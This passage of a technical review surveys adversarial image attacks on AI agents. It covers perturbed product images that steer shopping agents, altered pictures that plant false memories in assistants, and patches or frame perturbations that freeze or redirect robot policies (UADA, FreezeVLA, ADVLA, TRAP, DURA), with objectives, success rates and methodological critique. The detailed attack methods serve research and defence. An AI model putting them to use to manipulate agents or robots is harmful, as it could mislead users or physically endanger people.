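Nearly all of the effect comes from the text. Adding the image raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points on average, about one and a half standard errors if the rounds are independent. The image never lowered the rate, which makes a small real effect plausible, but these results don't support the claim that combining text and image makes the attack much stronger.

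In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues left the text alone and altered the thumbnail to suggest a feature that shoppers often search for, such as marble in a search for tables. Qwen chose the attacker's item 25.3% of the time, up from 6.5%, and GPT-4.1 chose it 18.8% of the time, up from 11.8%. They don't state the number of trials, but 170 would fit all four percentages. If that is the number, Qwen's increase is far more than chance would explain, but GPT-4.1's is less than two standard errors. Wu and colleagues' older CLIP attack raised GPT-4.1's rate by about one percentage point and had no effect on Qwen.

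Qwen may also have been an easier target because Jiang and colleagues tuned at least part of the attack on a Qwen model. They searched for effective concepts by measuring how likely an open Qwen-2.5-VL model was to choose the item. They name the 32-billion-parameter version in one place and the 7-billion one in another. The 32-billion version is also the victim that the attack influenced most.

GPT-4.1 shows the largest gap between the effect of altered pictures on its descriptions and their effect on its choices. Altered pictures changed its description in 62.5% of trials, but an altered thumbnail raised the rate at which it chose the item by only 7 percentage points. The two tests used different pictures and goals, so the ratio of these figures means little. A gap is still to be expected, because the agent also reads the items' titles and descriptions, and a table altered to look like marble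 gains no advantage over seven others that are marble.

A seller might do almost as well without altering the image. An older text attack that describes the item as the best made GPT-4.1 choose it in 70% of shopping rounds, against 71% for the combined attack. The combined attack is harder to notice, though. When GPT-4.1 had to pick out the one manipulated item among eight, it identified the older text attack 98% of the time, the combined attack 26% and altered images alone 20%.

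### From an altered picture to a false memory

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) extends FOA-Attack to assistants with long-term memory. Such an assistant may return to a misread picture for months, whereas a misread product photo affects one shopping trip. The extended attack adds a term that also moves the picture towards a false caption, because some memory systems store a description of each picture.

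These assistants save each turn of a conversation, including any picture, with an embedding. When the user later asks a question, the system gives a VLM the stored turns with the closest embeddings. Four of the five systems tested keep the picture itself, so the VLM can misread it again at every retrieval. The fifth, Mem0, has a VLM describe the picture when it arrives and extracts short written facts from the description. After one misreading, the record contains a false statement that later searches rely on.

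The attacker must alter the picture before it reaches the assistant, for example through a compromised image host or a web page from which the assistant saves pictures. In "poisoning", the picture belongs to an existing conversation, so the stored text may still describe it correctly. The assistant's memory might then record a user's spaniel as a different breed. In "injection", the user shares a picture on a new topic, such as a photo of a pasta dish that contains cheese. If the altered photo passes for a bowl of fruit, the assistant might later say that the dish is safe for someone with a dairy allergy.

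Bouzidi and colleagues report an average poisoning success rate of 61.6% across the five systems with GPT-4o, ranging from 37.2% to 81.5%. This rate counts answers that resemble the attacker's picture, and it largely tracks how often the system retrieves the altered turn. The share of later answers that a judge model marked correct is easier to interpret, and it fell by 12 to 21 percentage points, depending on the system. The systems could still answer many questions from the text of the conversation.

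The results also depend on the model that reads the memory. In one memory system, poisoning succeeded in 75.7% of cases with GPT-4o mini, 85.7% with GPT-4.1 and 89.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in only 6.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude's accuracy still fell from 55% to 48%, so the altered pictures seem to have interfered with its answers without producing the ones the attacker wanted. The published success rate for GPT-4o in the same system is 79.3% in one table and 89.2% in another, so all of these figures are best treated as approximate.

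Injection succeeded in 58.4% of cases on average with GPT-4o. Every rate published for GPT-4o is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 questions per memory system and a standard error of about 12 percentage points for each rate. For two of the four question types, "yes" counts as a success, for instance when the user asks whether a meal is safe. Bouzidi and colleagues report no results for the same new photos without the perturbation, so it isn't clear how often the model would have answered "yes" anyway.

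A larger problem is that the study's appendix may contradict its claim that the attacker changes only pixels. The appendix describes a procedure that also replaces the picture's caption. In the poisoning case, the new caption names the false answer at the beginning and again at the end. Elsewhere, the appendix describes the caption in the full attack as a description of the altered picture, which would fit the claim if a model wrote that caption from the pixels. But if the planted wording remained in the stored record, part of the measured effect would come from text. The study therefore makes visual attacks on memory plausible but doesn't establish how strong they are.

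These tests also measure only the assistant's answers. A false statement about an allergen could hurt someone who acts on it, but no assistant in the tests orders a meal or changes a prescription. Jiang and colleagues likewise record which item the agent picks, not whether a purchase goes through. The closest evidence for completed actions on closed models is still Wu and colleagues' 2024 CLIP attack, which had success rates of 10% to 19% on GPT-4o.

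### Three explanations of transfer

A pattern prepared on CLIP may affect GPT-5.6 partly because the closed model contains a public encoder or a close descendant of one. Open models do inherit encoders this way, and outsiders cannot rule it out for closed ones. Inheritance is the most direct explanation, but it is unlikely to account for all the results because the same images mislead models from three competing companies. If a closed model contained a literal copy of a surrogate, that surrogate alone should also be nearly sufficient to attack it, yet no single surrogate in Jia and colleagues' comparison exceeded 43% on any closed model.

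Similar training data could produce similar weaknesses in separately built encoders, but Jia and colleagues' results show that data cannot be the only factor. OpenAI trained ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on the same image-text pairs, and the two differ mainly in tile size. Yet ViT-B/16 was three times as effective as ViT-B/32 against GPT-4o, while only ViT-B/32 had any noticeable effect against Claude 3.5. How a model divides or processes an image evidently matters too.

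The remaining explanation is that many vision models learn similar features because those features are useful for recognising things. A perturbation that works on several surrogates would then contain faint versions of the features most networks use to recognise, for example, a dog. This would explain why perturbations transfer to so many different models, and why they transfer better when they are made to survive crops and colour changes. But the evidence is indirect. The 2026 tests included DINOv2, which learned without captions, but always alongside CLIP encoders, so they don't show whether a perturbation made without CLIP would transfer as well.

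Bouzidi and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They prepared the images on CLIP, then changed the encoder that their memory systems use for retrieval. With GME, an encoder built from a Qwen VLM, the systems still retrieved the altered turns at least 80% of the time, but with SigLIP two of the three systems did so only 15% to 45% of the time. Bouzidi and colleagues take the GME result as evidence that the weakness lies in features common to many encoders.

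Retrieval is a poor measure of visual transfer, because the text stored with a picture can also cause it to be retrieved. In one of Bouzidi and colleagues' defence tests, two systems kept retrieving the altered turns after a filter had removed most of the false captions, which they attribute to the remaining text. The contrast between SigLIP and GME is also odd if it reflects visual transfer, since SigLIP's training is closer to CLIP's than GME's is. A cleaner experiment would train encoders that differ only in data, architecture or objective and compare how far the same perturbation moves their image embeddings. None of these studies does that, so features shared between encoders are still the best explanation of the broad pattern, but they have not been shown to cause it.

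## Steering a robot by altering its digital camera frames

A robot's policy acts on digital frames from its cameras, so an attacker who changes those frames before they reach the policy can influence the robot without touching anything in the room. In simulation, such changes have raised a robot policy's failure rate to 100%. Making a robot do a task the attacker chose instead is harder, but an attack on policies that reason in words or sketches has done this in about half of its simulated trials.

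Published attacks aim at different outcomes. Task failure means only that the robot didn't finish the user's task in time, whatever it did instead. Freezing means the robot stops moving. Sustained control means it keeps working towards a goal the attacker chose. Researchers have demonstrated task failure and sustained control in full simulated runs, but the main study of freezing tested only single images.

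### What access to the frames requires

The attacker needs access to the frames between the camera and the policy, for example in the camera's software, in the computer that runs the model or on the network that links the two. The altered frame has to arrive on time and without causing a fault that would stop the robot. Studies of digital attacks assume this access and test the attacks in simulators, where the researchers' own program passes each frame to the policy. They also assume that the attacker knows the policy's weights, or at least those of its vision encoder.

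An attacker who can alter the camera frames can add a faint perturbation to the whole frame or overwrite part of it with a patch. A patch can cause failures just by hiding part of the scene. When Pang and colleagues pasted a plain grey patch over 5% of the frame at random places, OpenVLA's task success rate on LIBERO fell from 68.8% to 48.2%. A patch of random noise lowered it to 49.0%. A fair test therefore compares an adversarial patch with both a clean frame and a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place.

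### Errors that grow and errors that fade

OpenVLA chooses each movement from a new frame, so it has a chance to correct earlier mistakes. Suppose that an attack pushes the robot's hand off course by d at each step and that the policy corrects a share k of the deviation that already exists. The deviation e then develops as

$$e_{t+1}=(1-k)\,e_t+d$$

If the attacker alters a single frame, the deviation starts at d and shrinks. With k = 0.2, about a tenth of it is left after ten steps. If the attacker alters every frame, the deviation grows to d/k, or 5d, where the corrections balance the pushes. Without correction, it would reach 10d after ten steps and keep growing.

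This sum leaves out features of real robots that can help or hinder an attacker. The policy corrects its course using the same frames that the attacker alters, so an attack can reduce k as well as add d. Some mistakes, such as knocking over a bottle, cannot be corrected. But a wrong movement also changes what the camera sees. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *FreezeVLA* that this change can quickly cancel the effect of a perturbation made for the old view.

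Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write that errors in one dimension of movement tend to spread and grow during a task. The patch is in every frame of their simulated runs, so the runs show the effect of a lasting disturbance but don't measure how well a policy recovers from one bad frame.

### One bin or half the range

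OpenVLA's action tokens stand for values on a normalised scale, on which −1 and 1 are the 1st and 99th percentiles that bound its bins. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, gives a conversion that amounts to

$$a_{\text{robot}}=q_{01}+\frac{a+1}{2}\,(q_{99}-q_{01})$$

where a is the normalised value and q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the two percentiles in the robot's own units. The gripper usually keeps a separate scale.

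If 256 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1, each is 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. (OpenVLA treats the 256 values as bin edges, which leaves 255 bins of almost the same width.) Even without an attack, replacing an exact value with the centre of its bin causes an error of up to half a bin, according to PyTorch's documentation. A shift of one bin is only twice that maximum, whereas a jump from 0 to 1, half the range, is 128 bins.

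The standard attack on a classifier makes the right answer less likely, regardless of which wrong answer replaces it. Against OpenVLA, it may succeed by moving the output only to an adjacent bin. Wang, Han and colleagues use this attack as a baseline and propose three objectives that account for the size or direction of the movement.

### Large errors, wrong directions and chosen values

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) tries to make each movement as wrong as the scale allows. For each dimension i that it attacks, it looks up which end of the range lies farther from the right action and calls this value y^far. It then minimises

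$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_i\Big(\sum_b p_{i,b}\,v_b-y_i^{\text{far}}\Big)^2$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to bin b, and v is the position of that bin on the scale. The inner sum is the average bin position, weighted by probability. It changes smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker gets a useful gradient even while the most likely bin stays the same.

The average can differ a lot from the robot's action, because OpenVLA executes the most likely bin. Suppose the right value is 0.2, which makes −1 the target. If the model assigns 51% probability to 0.2 and 49% to −1, the objective has moved the average to about −0.39, about halfway from 0.2 to the target, but the hand still moves by 0.2.

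The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) considers the three position values together as an arrow in space. If u is the right movement and u′ the movement under attack, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPA}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{u'\cdot u}{\|u'\|\,\|u\|}+\frac{\beta}{\|u'-u\|_2}\right]$$

The first term is the cosine similarity of the two arrows, which is lowest when the hand moves in exactly the opposite direction. The second term falls as the distance between the arrows grows. The constants α and β weight the two terms.

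In the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), the attacker picks a value for one or more dimensions and maximises the probability of the token for that value. Wang, Han and colleagues set the target to 0 throughout. If they mean 0 on the normalised scale, this is the midpoint between the two percentiles, which means no movement only if the percentiles are equally far from zero. With percentiles of −1 and +3 centimetres, for example, a target of 0 would move the hand forward 1 centimetre at every step. In the runs they plotted, the hand moved less along the attacked axis, so the target seems to have meant little or no movement.

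They prepared patches on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long and pasted them into the frames of simulated runs, in places where they didn't cover the robot or the objects. They ran each of the suite's ten tasks 50 times. The table shows the white-box case, in which the patches were tested on the same version of OpenVLA. "Discrepancy" is the error in a movement as a share of the largest possible error.

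| Attack | Dimensions attacked | Discrepancy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.3% |
| Random-noise patch | – | – | 48.4% |
| Baseline (away from the right token) | x position | 14.1% | 100% |
| UADA | x position | 21.0% | 100% |
| Baseline | all three positions | 11.4% | 100% |
| UADA | all three positions | 17.9% | 100% |
| UPA | all three positions | 14.5% | 96.8% |
| TMA | all three positions | – | 100% |

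The random-noise patch hardly raised the failure rate, so the adversarial patterns, rather than objects hidden by the patch, must account for nearly all of the increase. The failure rates are little help in identifying the best objective, because even the baseline reached 100%. UADA produced larger errors. For a correct action in the middle of the range, a discrepancy of 21% is an error of 0.21, or about 27 bins. But larger errors didn't always mean more failures. UPA caused larger movement errors than the baseline, yet the robot still completed its task in about 3% of the UPA runs.

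In TMA's tests, a run counts as a failure if it exceeds a time limit based on the training data, so a robot can fail just by moving its hand too little along one axis. Fixing a single value gave a failure rate of 100% for five of the seven dimensions and 96.4% for the gripper. The rate was lowest for rotation about the x axis, at 87.6%, probably because many tasks don't need it. Wang, Han and colleagues didn't report how often the robot made the chosen movement during these runs. The results therefore show that a targeted objective can cause task failure over whole runs, but not that an attacker can choose where the hand goes.

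They also made patches using BridgeData V2's recordings of real robots. They call this the "physical" setting, but they tested these patches in the LIBERO simulator too. Their only test on a real robot used a UR10e arm with one fixed camera and a patch made with UADA. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, they report that the attack succeeded more than 43% of the time. They give no failure rate for the same arm without the patch, so we don't know how many of these failures the patch caused.

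### Making the robot stand still

A robot that stops can do harm too, for instance by blocking a production line. Wang, Li and colleagues studied attacks that freeze a robot and argue that this is a more stable aim than making it move wrongly. If the robot doesn't move, the camera's view stays the same and the perturbation still fits it. An operator may also mistake a motionless robot for one that has finished or is waiting.

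The attack raises the probability of a token that ends or prevents movement. For OpenVLA, this token means "do nothing", and for SpatialVLA, an open policy designed to handle three-dimensional space better, it ends a sequence of actions. The attacker knows the model's weights but not the instruction the user will give.

The image therefore has to work with many instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues start from 20 and search for rewordings that make the robot harder to freeze, replacing one word at a time with a synonym from a dictionary. They then adjust the image to freeze the robot even under these hard instructions, and repeat both steps. If 𝒫 is the set of instructions and ℓ is the loss for the freezing token, they seek

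$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{c\in\mathcal{P}}\ \max_{c'\in\text{Syn}(c)}\ \ell(x',c')$$

The dictionary replaces words without regard to context, so the rewordings soon stop making sense. "Put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and, later, "put the bowl on the see cable car". They may still be useful, since they make the image work over a wider range of inputs.

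They tested the images with LIBERO's own instructions, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. The table shows the share of images that froze the model, averaged over LIBERO's four suites.

| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Image prepared with one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| Image prepared with 20 generated instructions | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
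| FreezeVLA (20 generated instructions, reworded) | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

Most of the gain comes from using many instructions. The rewording adds only 2 to 3 percentage points for two of the models and about 11 for π0.

The figures for π0 are hard to interpret. Wang, Li and colleagues write that π0, too, ends its actions with a special token, but the design Black and colleagues describe produces a fixed-length chunk of actions by flow matching and has no such token. Perhaps the tests used a variant of π0 that emits action tokens.

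A more important limit is that the success rate is measured per image. Wang, Li and colleagues describe no runs in which a simulated robot receives altered frames, stops and stays still. Their argument that the view stays the same makes lasting paralysis plausible, but people and other objects may move through the scene, and the user may give a new instruction. An attacker with continuous access could alter each new frame, but would have to compute a new perturbation each time.

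### A new perturbation for every frame

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) computes a new perturbation for every frame and discards it after use. The attacker knows OpenVLA's vision encoder and projector but not the language model behind them. The attack changes the pixels in a few small steps to push the projected tile vectors away from their clean values, which is the same objective as for the universal perturbations described earlier. The attacker doesn't choose an action and cannot calculate which one will result.

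Zhang and colleagues also tried to concentrate the changes where the encoder's attention is strongest. One variant scales each pixel's gradient by the attention on that part of the image, and another changes only the 10% of tiles that get the most attention. They ran the attacks on whole LIBERO tasks, with 500 runs per suite. The table gives the average failure rates under attack. The average was 23.5% on clean frames and about 25% under random noise.

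| Limit per pixel and number of steps | Whole frame | Weighted by attention | Most attended tenth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 2 steps | 39.2% | 47.4% | 39.1% |
| 4/255, 4 steps | 90.7% | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| 4/255, 6 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With six steps, a limit of 4/255 made every run fail. That is a quarter of the 16/255 that most of the web studies allow. Both the limit and the number of steps increase between the first two rows, so we can't separate their effects. The last two rows show that extra steps make the attack more effective even when the limit stays the same.

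Changing a tenth of the tiles worked as well as changing all of them and made the perturbation much less visible. This doesn't prove that choosing tiles by attention helps, because Zhang and colleagues didn't try changing a random tenth. In their examples, attention falls mainly on the robot's arm. Some of Wang, Han and colleagues' patches look like the joints of an arm, which also suggests that OpenVLA relies heavily on seeing the arm, though neither study tests this directly.

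The clean failure rate of 23.5% probably comes from an earlier publication. The rate for the spatial suite is 15.3%, which is impossible with 500 runs because it would mean 76.5 failures. Pang and colleagues measured an average of 31.3% for OpenVLA on the same four suites. The difference matters little when an attack raises the failure rate to 100%, but it matters for weak attacks such as the one in the table's first row.

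The attack's speed would be a serious problem outside the simulator. Each step takes about 0.06 seconds on an H100, a powerful data-centre card, so four to six steps take 0.24 to 0.36 seconds. OpenVLA takes about 0.17 seconds per action on a consumer card. A simulator pauses during the calculation, but a real robot would slow down noticeably. If the policy had to wait for each altered frame, its rate would drop from six actions a second to between 1.9 and 2.5. A policy that takes in new images only every half-second, as π0 does on some robots, would give the attacker more time.

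A fixed patch avoids the delay because the attacker computes it beforehand. Zhang and colleagues report that one UADA patch took about 15 hours to prepare on the same type of card. After that, the attacker only has to paste it into each frame.

### Taking over the robot's reasoning

Some newer policies produce intermediate steps before they act. For example, GraspVLA predicts a box around the object to pick up, MolmoAct sketches the path the hand should take, and InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words. Developers add such reasoning to help policies with unfamiliar tasks and to make them easier to understand. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found that this reasoning also gives an attacker a way to control the robot.

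The researchers first measured how strongly the reasoning determines the action, without any attack. In some runs, they hid the instruction after the model had written its reasoning. GraspVLA still completed 92.6% of its tasks, compared with 94.2% normally, while MolmoAct fell from 50.4% to 17.4%. In other runs, they paired the reasoning for one object with an instruction to pick up another. GraspVLA followed the reasoning in 94.2% of these runs and never followed the instruction. MolmoAct followed the reasoning in 12.9% and the instruction in 16.3%. In the rest, it completed neither task.

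TRAP uses a patch to change the reasoning. The attacker takes a clean run in which the model was asked to do what the attacker wants, and records its reasoning R\* and actions a\*. For a policy with action tokens, the patch then has to minimise

$$-\log P(R^*\mid\tilde x,c)\;-\;\lambda\,\log P(a^*\mid R^*,\tilde x,c)$$

where x̃ is the frame with the patch and c is the user's real instruction. The first term makes the attacker's reasoning likely, and the second makes the matching action likely once the model has written that reasoning. For policies with continuous actions, the second term measures the squared distance between the two movements.

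Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker places a printed patch in the scene and cannot change the frames directly. Their simulated tests are still relevant here because they simulate the patch by replacing a region of pixels in every frame. An attack counts as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task, such as picking up the cola can when the user asked for the orange. They used each patch for one pair of tasks.

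| Attack | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Actions only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
| TRAP (reasoning and actions) | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |

These results are good evidence of sustained control in simulation because they cover whole runs and the robot almost never did the attacker's task by accident. The patches worked nearly as well when the objects lay in new positions, with an average success rate of 51.6%.

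The attack on actions alone never succeeded against GraspVLA, as the earlier test would predict for a policy that follows its reasoning and ignores the instruction when the two conflict. Under the reasoning-only attack, InstructVLA wrote the attacker's subtask, but its movements often broke down into repetition. As with web agents, manipulating the answer does not guarantee the matching action. MolmoAct's 48.1% may be near the maximum for any attack, because the policy completes only about half of its ordinary tasks.

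In one test, MolmoAct's behavior changed with the size of the patch. When the patch covered about 1.9% of the image, it mostly did what the user wanted. At 2.6% it hardly moved, and with larger patches it increasingly did what the attacker wanted. Counting only task failures would not distinguish hardly moving from following the attacker.

Objects and the robot's arm can cover a patch placed in the scene, but an attacker with access to the camera frames could paste the patch into each frame on top of them. In simulation, covering the central tenth of the patch cut the attack's success rate to 2.8% on MolmoAct, 20.0% on InstructVLA and zero on GraspVLA. With a printed patch in front of a real arm, Huang and colleagues kept control to the end of the task in 5 of 15 trials.

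The TRAP paper describes the attack as the first to control a robot's behaviour through its reasoning. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also studies control over whole movements.

Attacks that control the robot's behaviour seem to depend much more on the user's instruction than attacks that freeze it. On one task chosen for its high success rate, rewording the instruction reduced the attack's success rate only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct, but from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA. Huang and colleagues also tried to make one patch produce the same behaviour under several different instructions. When the instructions named objects in the scene, the patch succeeded in 0.7% of runs on MolmoAct, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 25.0% on InstructVLA. The rates were between 21% and 65% when the instructions named objects that weren't there. An attacker who wants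 to choose the robot's task therefore has to know roughly what the user will ask for, or read the instruction as well as the frames and select a patch to match.

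## Adversarial patches placed in front of real robots

An attacker who puts a printed patch in the scene has less control over the pixels that reach the policy than one who alters the camera frames. Several teams have still used printed patches to make real arms freeze, fail or pick up the wrong object. Their trials are small and often lack a simple control in which a harmless printed picture of the same size is put in the same place.

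### From the printed pattern to the camera's pixels

Printers and cameras both alter colours. For TRAP's physical trials, Huang and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how a printed colour would look to the robot's camera. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), Ye, Chen and colleagues photographed a printed colour chart with the robot's camera and fitted a polynomial to the differences. Both teams applied their correction while optimising the patch, so that it would not rely on colours that printing and photography distort.

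For a flat sheet, the effect of the viewing angle follows an exact formula. A point (u, v) on the sheet appears in the image at

$$x=\frac{h_{11}u+h_{12}v+h_{13}}{h_{31}u+h_{32}v+h_{33}},\qquad y=\frac{h_{21}u+h_{22}v+h_{23}}{h_{31}u+h_{32}v+h_{33}}$$

The constants depend on where the camera and the sheet are. The denominator grows with distance from the camera, so the far edge of the sheet looks smaller than the near edge. The formula fails if the sheet curls.

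Attackers use expectation over transformation to handle conditions they can't measure in advance, but it averages only over the transformations they include. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, avoid part of the problem of changing viewing angles by putting their pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres, which has the same outline from every side. They optimised the pattern over all rotations but varied the ball's apparent size by only 20% either way. Halving the camera's distance from the ball doubles its apparent size, which is far outside that range.

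Lighting is harder to cover. Ye and colleagues vary brightness at random, but a single brightness factor poorly models a lamp that lights half the table. Lighting alone can also make a robot fail. In the simulations of *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), randomly placed spotlights cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open policy, to less than half its normal rate. A fair trial therefore needs the same lighting with and without the patch.

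Distance also matters because a patch's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance from the camera. A sheet facing the camera that fills 4% of the frame would fill only 1% at twice the distance. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested patch sizes in simulation with DURA, an attack described below. Patches that filled up to 1% of the image had a modest effect, but the failure rate reached 77% when they filled 2% and 99% when they filled 5%. Doubling the distance could therefore greatly weaken an effective patch.

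When a robot has two cameras, both must see the same physical patch from their own positions, a constraint that digital attacks can ignore. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, model this for a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist. They project a single patch into both views and compare its depth with the scene's at each pixel, so that anything in front of the patch covers it. As the hand moves, the patch stays still on the table but changes size and shape in the wrist camera's view.

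Yang and colleagues used a two-armed robot with three cameras and report that their ball still reduced success considerably when only one camera could see it. The untargeted attack lowered the average success rates of two policies, π0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9% over 13 simulated tasks with ten random starts each. They also tested a physical ball on a real two-armed robot and report a "sim-to-real transfer rate" of 81.4% to 82.2%. This rate seems to compare the ball's effect on the real robot with its effect in simulation, rather than measure how often the robot failed.

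### When the sheet itself gets in the way

If a sheet covers the bowl, a policy without memory of earlier frames, such as OpenVLA, can only estimate the bowl's position from the instruction and the rest of the scene. If the sheet hides the gripper, the policy may be unable to detect whether the gripper is holding anything. Neither problem depends on what is printed on the sheet.

*VLAGuard* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a random patch raised OpenVLA's average failure rate on LIBERO from 23.2% to 49.5%, and optimised patches raised it to 100%. The random patch caused one of its largest increases on the suite that varies the objects, from 11.6% to 44.6%.

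A meaningless patch can do harm even when it doesn't hide any objects. Liu, Lin and colleagues placed a simulated sheet 25 centimetres wide under the object the robot had to move, so the object stayed in view. They tested FastWAM, a policy related to VLAs that also learns to predict how a scene will change. A random pattern on the sheet lowered FastWAM's success rate from 95.5% to 62.25%, with 400 runs per condition. The likely cause is the unfamiliar background, which may also make the object harder to pick out.

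Patches optimised on FastWAM lowered its success rate further, to between 32.5% and 35.25%. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the same patches to three fixed places on the table, the rate rose to between 73% and 86%. In those places, the optimised patches did less damage than a random patch under the right object.

A patch's position can also determine which part of a task fails. In six simulated tasks that involve two movable objects, Liu, Lin and colleagues put a patch under the second object. FastWAM completed at most one of 60 runs, but it handled the first object correctly in more than 90% of the failures. The test had no random patch for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the optimised pattern. The researchers also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but the main text doesn't give the number of runs, the robot model or the tasks.

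### DURA: a patch that looks like an ordinary picture

Most adversarial patches look like coloured noise, so anyone who works near the robot might remove them. DURA, published in August 2026, produces patches that look more like ordinary pictures. The attacker can place one patch in the robot's view but cannot change the instruction or the policy. The attacker wants the robot to take a chosen action, such as standing still or moving forward, whenever the patch is visible.

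DURA starts from a harmless picture and uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It adds some noise to a compressed version of the picture and then removes it again, nudging the result towards the attacker's goal at each step. Write z for the compressed picture under attack and z^anc for the same picture restored without an attack. One step is

$$z_{t-1}=\text{Denoise}\big((1-\alpha)\,z_t+\alpha\,z_t^{\text{anc}}\big)-s\,g_t$$

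The constant α pulls the picture back towards the harmless version, and s sets how far each step moves it in the attack direction g. The attacker computes g from gradients if the policy's weights are available. Otherwise, the attacker tries many random variations, records the action the policy outputs for each, and combines the variations according to how close their actions come to the target.

The query-based attack doesn't require the policy's weights, but the attacker must be able to query the policy freely. The default budget is 204,800 queries per patch. OpenVLA produces six actions a second on a consumer graphics card, so this would take more than nine hours even if each query needed only one image.

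Han, Yao and colleagues pasted the patches into simulated LIBERO runs. The table shows average failure rates over the four suites. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs action tokens.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Clean patch (the harmless picture) | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Older query-based attack | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA, queries only | 86.0% | 100% |
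| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |

Han, Yao and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures count any failure, not only the outcome the attack targets. The fairest baseline is the clean patch. Against OpenVLA, the white-box attack raises the failure rate by 60.5 percentage points over that baseline, and the query-based attack raises it by 46.5. The query-based gain is much smaller on the long tasks, where the clean patch alone caused 67% of runs to fail and DURA caused 80% to fail. The older query-based attack did little more harm than the clean patch.

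A second set of results also comes from LIBERO simulations, despite being labeled "Physical". For this set, the attackers prepared the patches on a model trained on recordings of real robots. The white-box attack again caused every run to fail, and the query-based attack caused 79.3% to fail.

Attack precision is the share of steps in which the robot does what the attacker wants. It was 82.0% for OpenVLA under the white-box attack and 67.3% under the query-based one. Without a patch, 25.0% of steps matched the target. Han, Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the robot freezes because of the optimised pattern rather than the presence of a patch. But they give no attack precision for the clean patch, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of having any patch in view.

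The real-robot trial used a Franka arm, one fixed camera and a printed patch. Without the patch, the arm completed its task of putting a slice of bread in a basket. In another run, the arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when the experimenters removed it and stopped again when they put it back. The attack was meant to stop the arm, and the experimenters also report making it move forward incorrectly.

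Repeatedly inserting and removing the sheet gives good evidence that it caused the arm to stop, because a robot that had broken down would not have resumed. It doesn't show that the printed pattern was responsible, because Han, Yao and colleagues report no trial with a harmless print of the same size. They also don't say how many times they ran the test. They used automatic image measures to judge how natural the patches look, and didn't test whether people near a robot would overlook them.

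### A patch prepared from the start of a run

Many attacks use recordings of whole runs to prepare a patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind UADA) limits the attacker to the first 10 to 40 frames and the robot's actions and positions during that time. The attacker must then make one fixed patch that works for the rest of the run. The researchers call this access "grey-box", but the method uses the model's attention maps and gradients, so it is close to white-box access.

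The attacker uses attention to choose where the patch goes. In the last available frame, the attacker scores each image tile by the strongest attention it receives from any word of the instruction, then places the patch over the three-by-three block of tiles with the highest total score. The patch covers nine of OpenVLA's 256 tiles, or 3.5% of the image.

The attacker then optimises the pattern with two losses. Let c be the centre of the model's attention for a noun n in frame t and ĉ the same centre with the patch present. Let û be the direction in which the robot moves under attack, and d\* a direction that would bend its path sharply. The losses are

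$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{t,n}\|\hat c_{n,t}-c_{n,t}\|^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}=-\sum_t\cos(\hat u_t,d^*)$$

The first falls as attention moves away from the objects in the instruction, and the second falls as the robot turns towards the bend. The attacker finds d\* by sampling many directions and keeping the one that would add the most curvature to the path so far.

In simulation, with 1,000 runs per LIBERO suite, patches made from 10 frames succeeded in 58.7% of runs on average, counting any task failure as a success for the attack. With 30 frames the rate was 81.0%, compared with about 59% for UADA under the same limits on frames and optimisation steps. Using 40 frames brought no further improvement. These rates may cover only runs that the robot would otherwise have completed, because UADA scored just 12.0% on the long tasks with 10 frames, while OpenVLA usually fails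 46% of those tasks without an attack.

Preparation is quick, but an attacker would often still be too slow to act in the middle of a run. OpenVLA takes about five seconds to process thirty frames. At that speed, the longest permitted runs in the four suites last between 37 and 87 seconds. After the thirty frames, computing the patch takes another 47 to 53 seconds on a data-centre card, and the attacker must then print it. The method seems better suited to a robot that repeats the same job.

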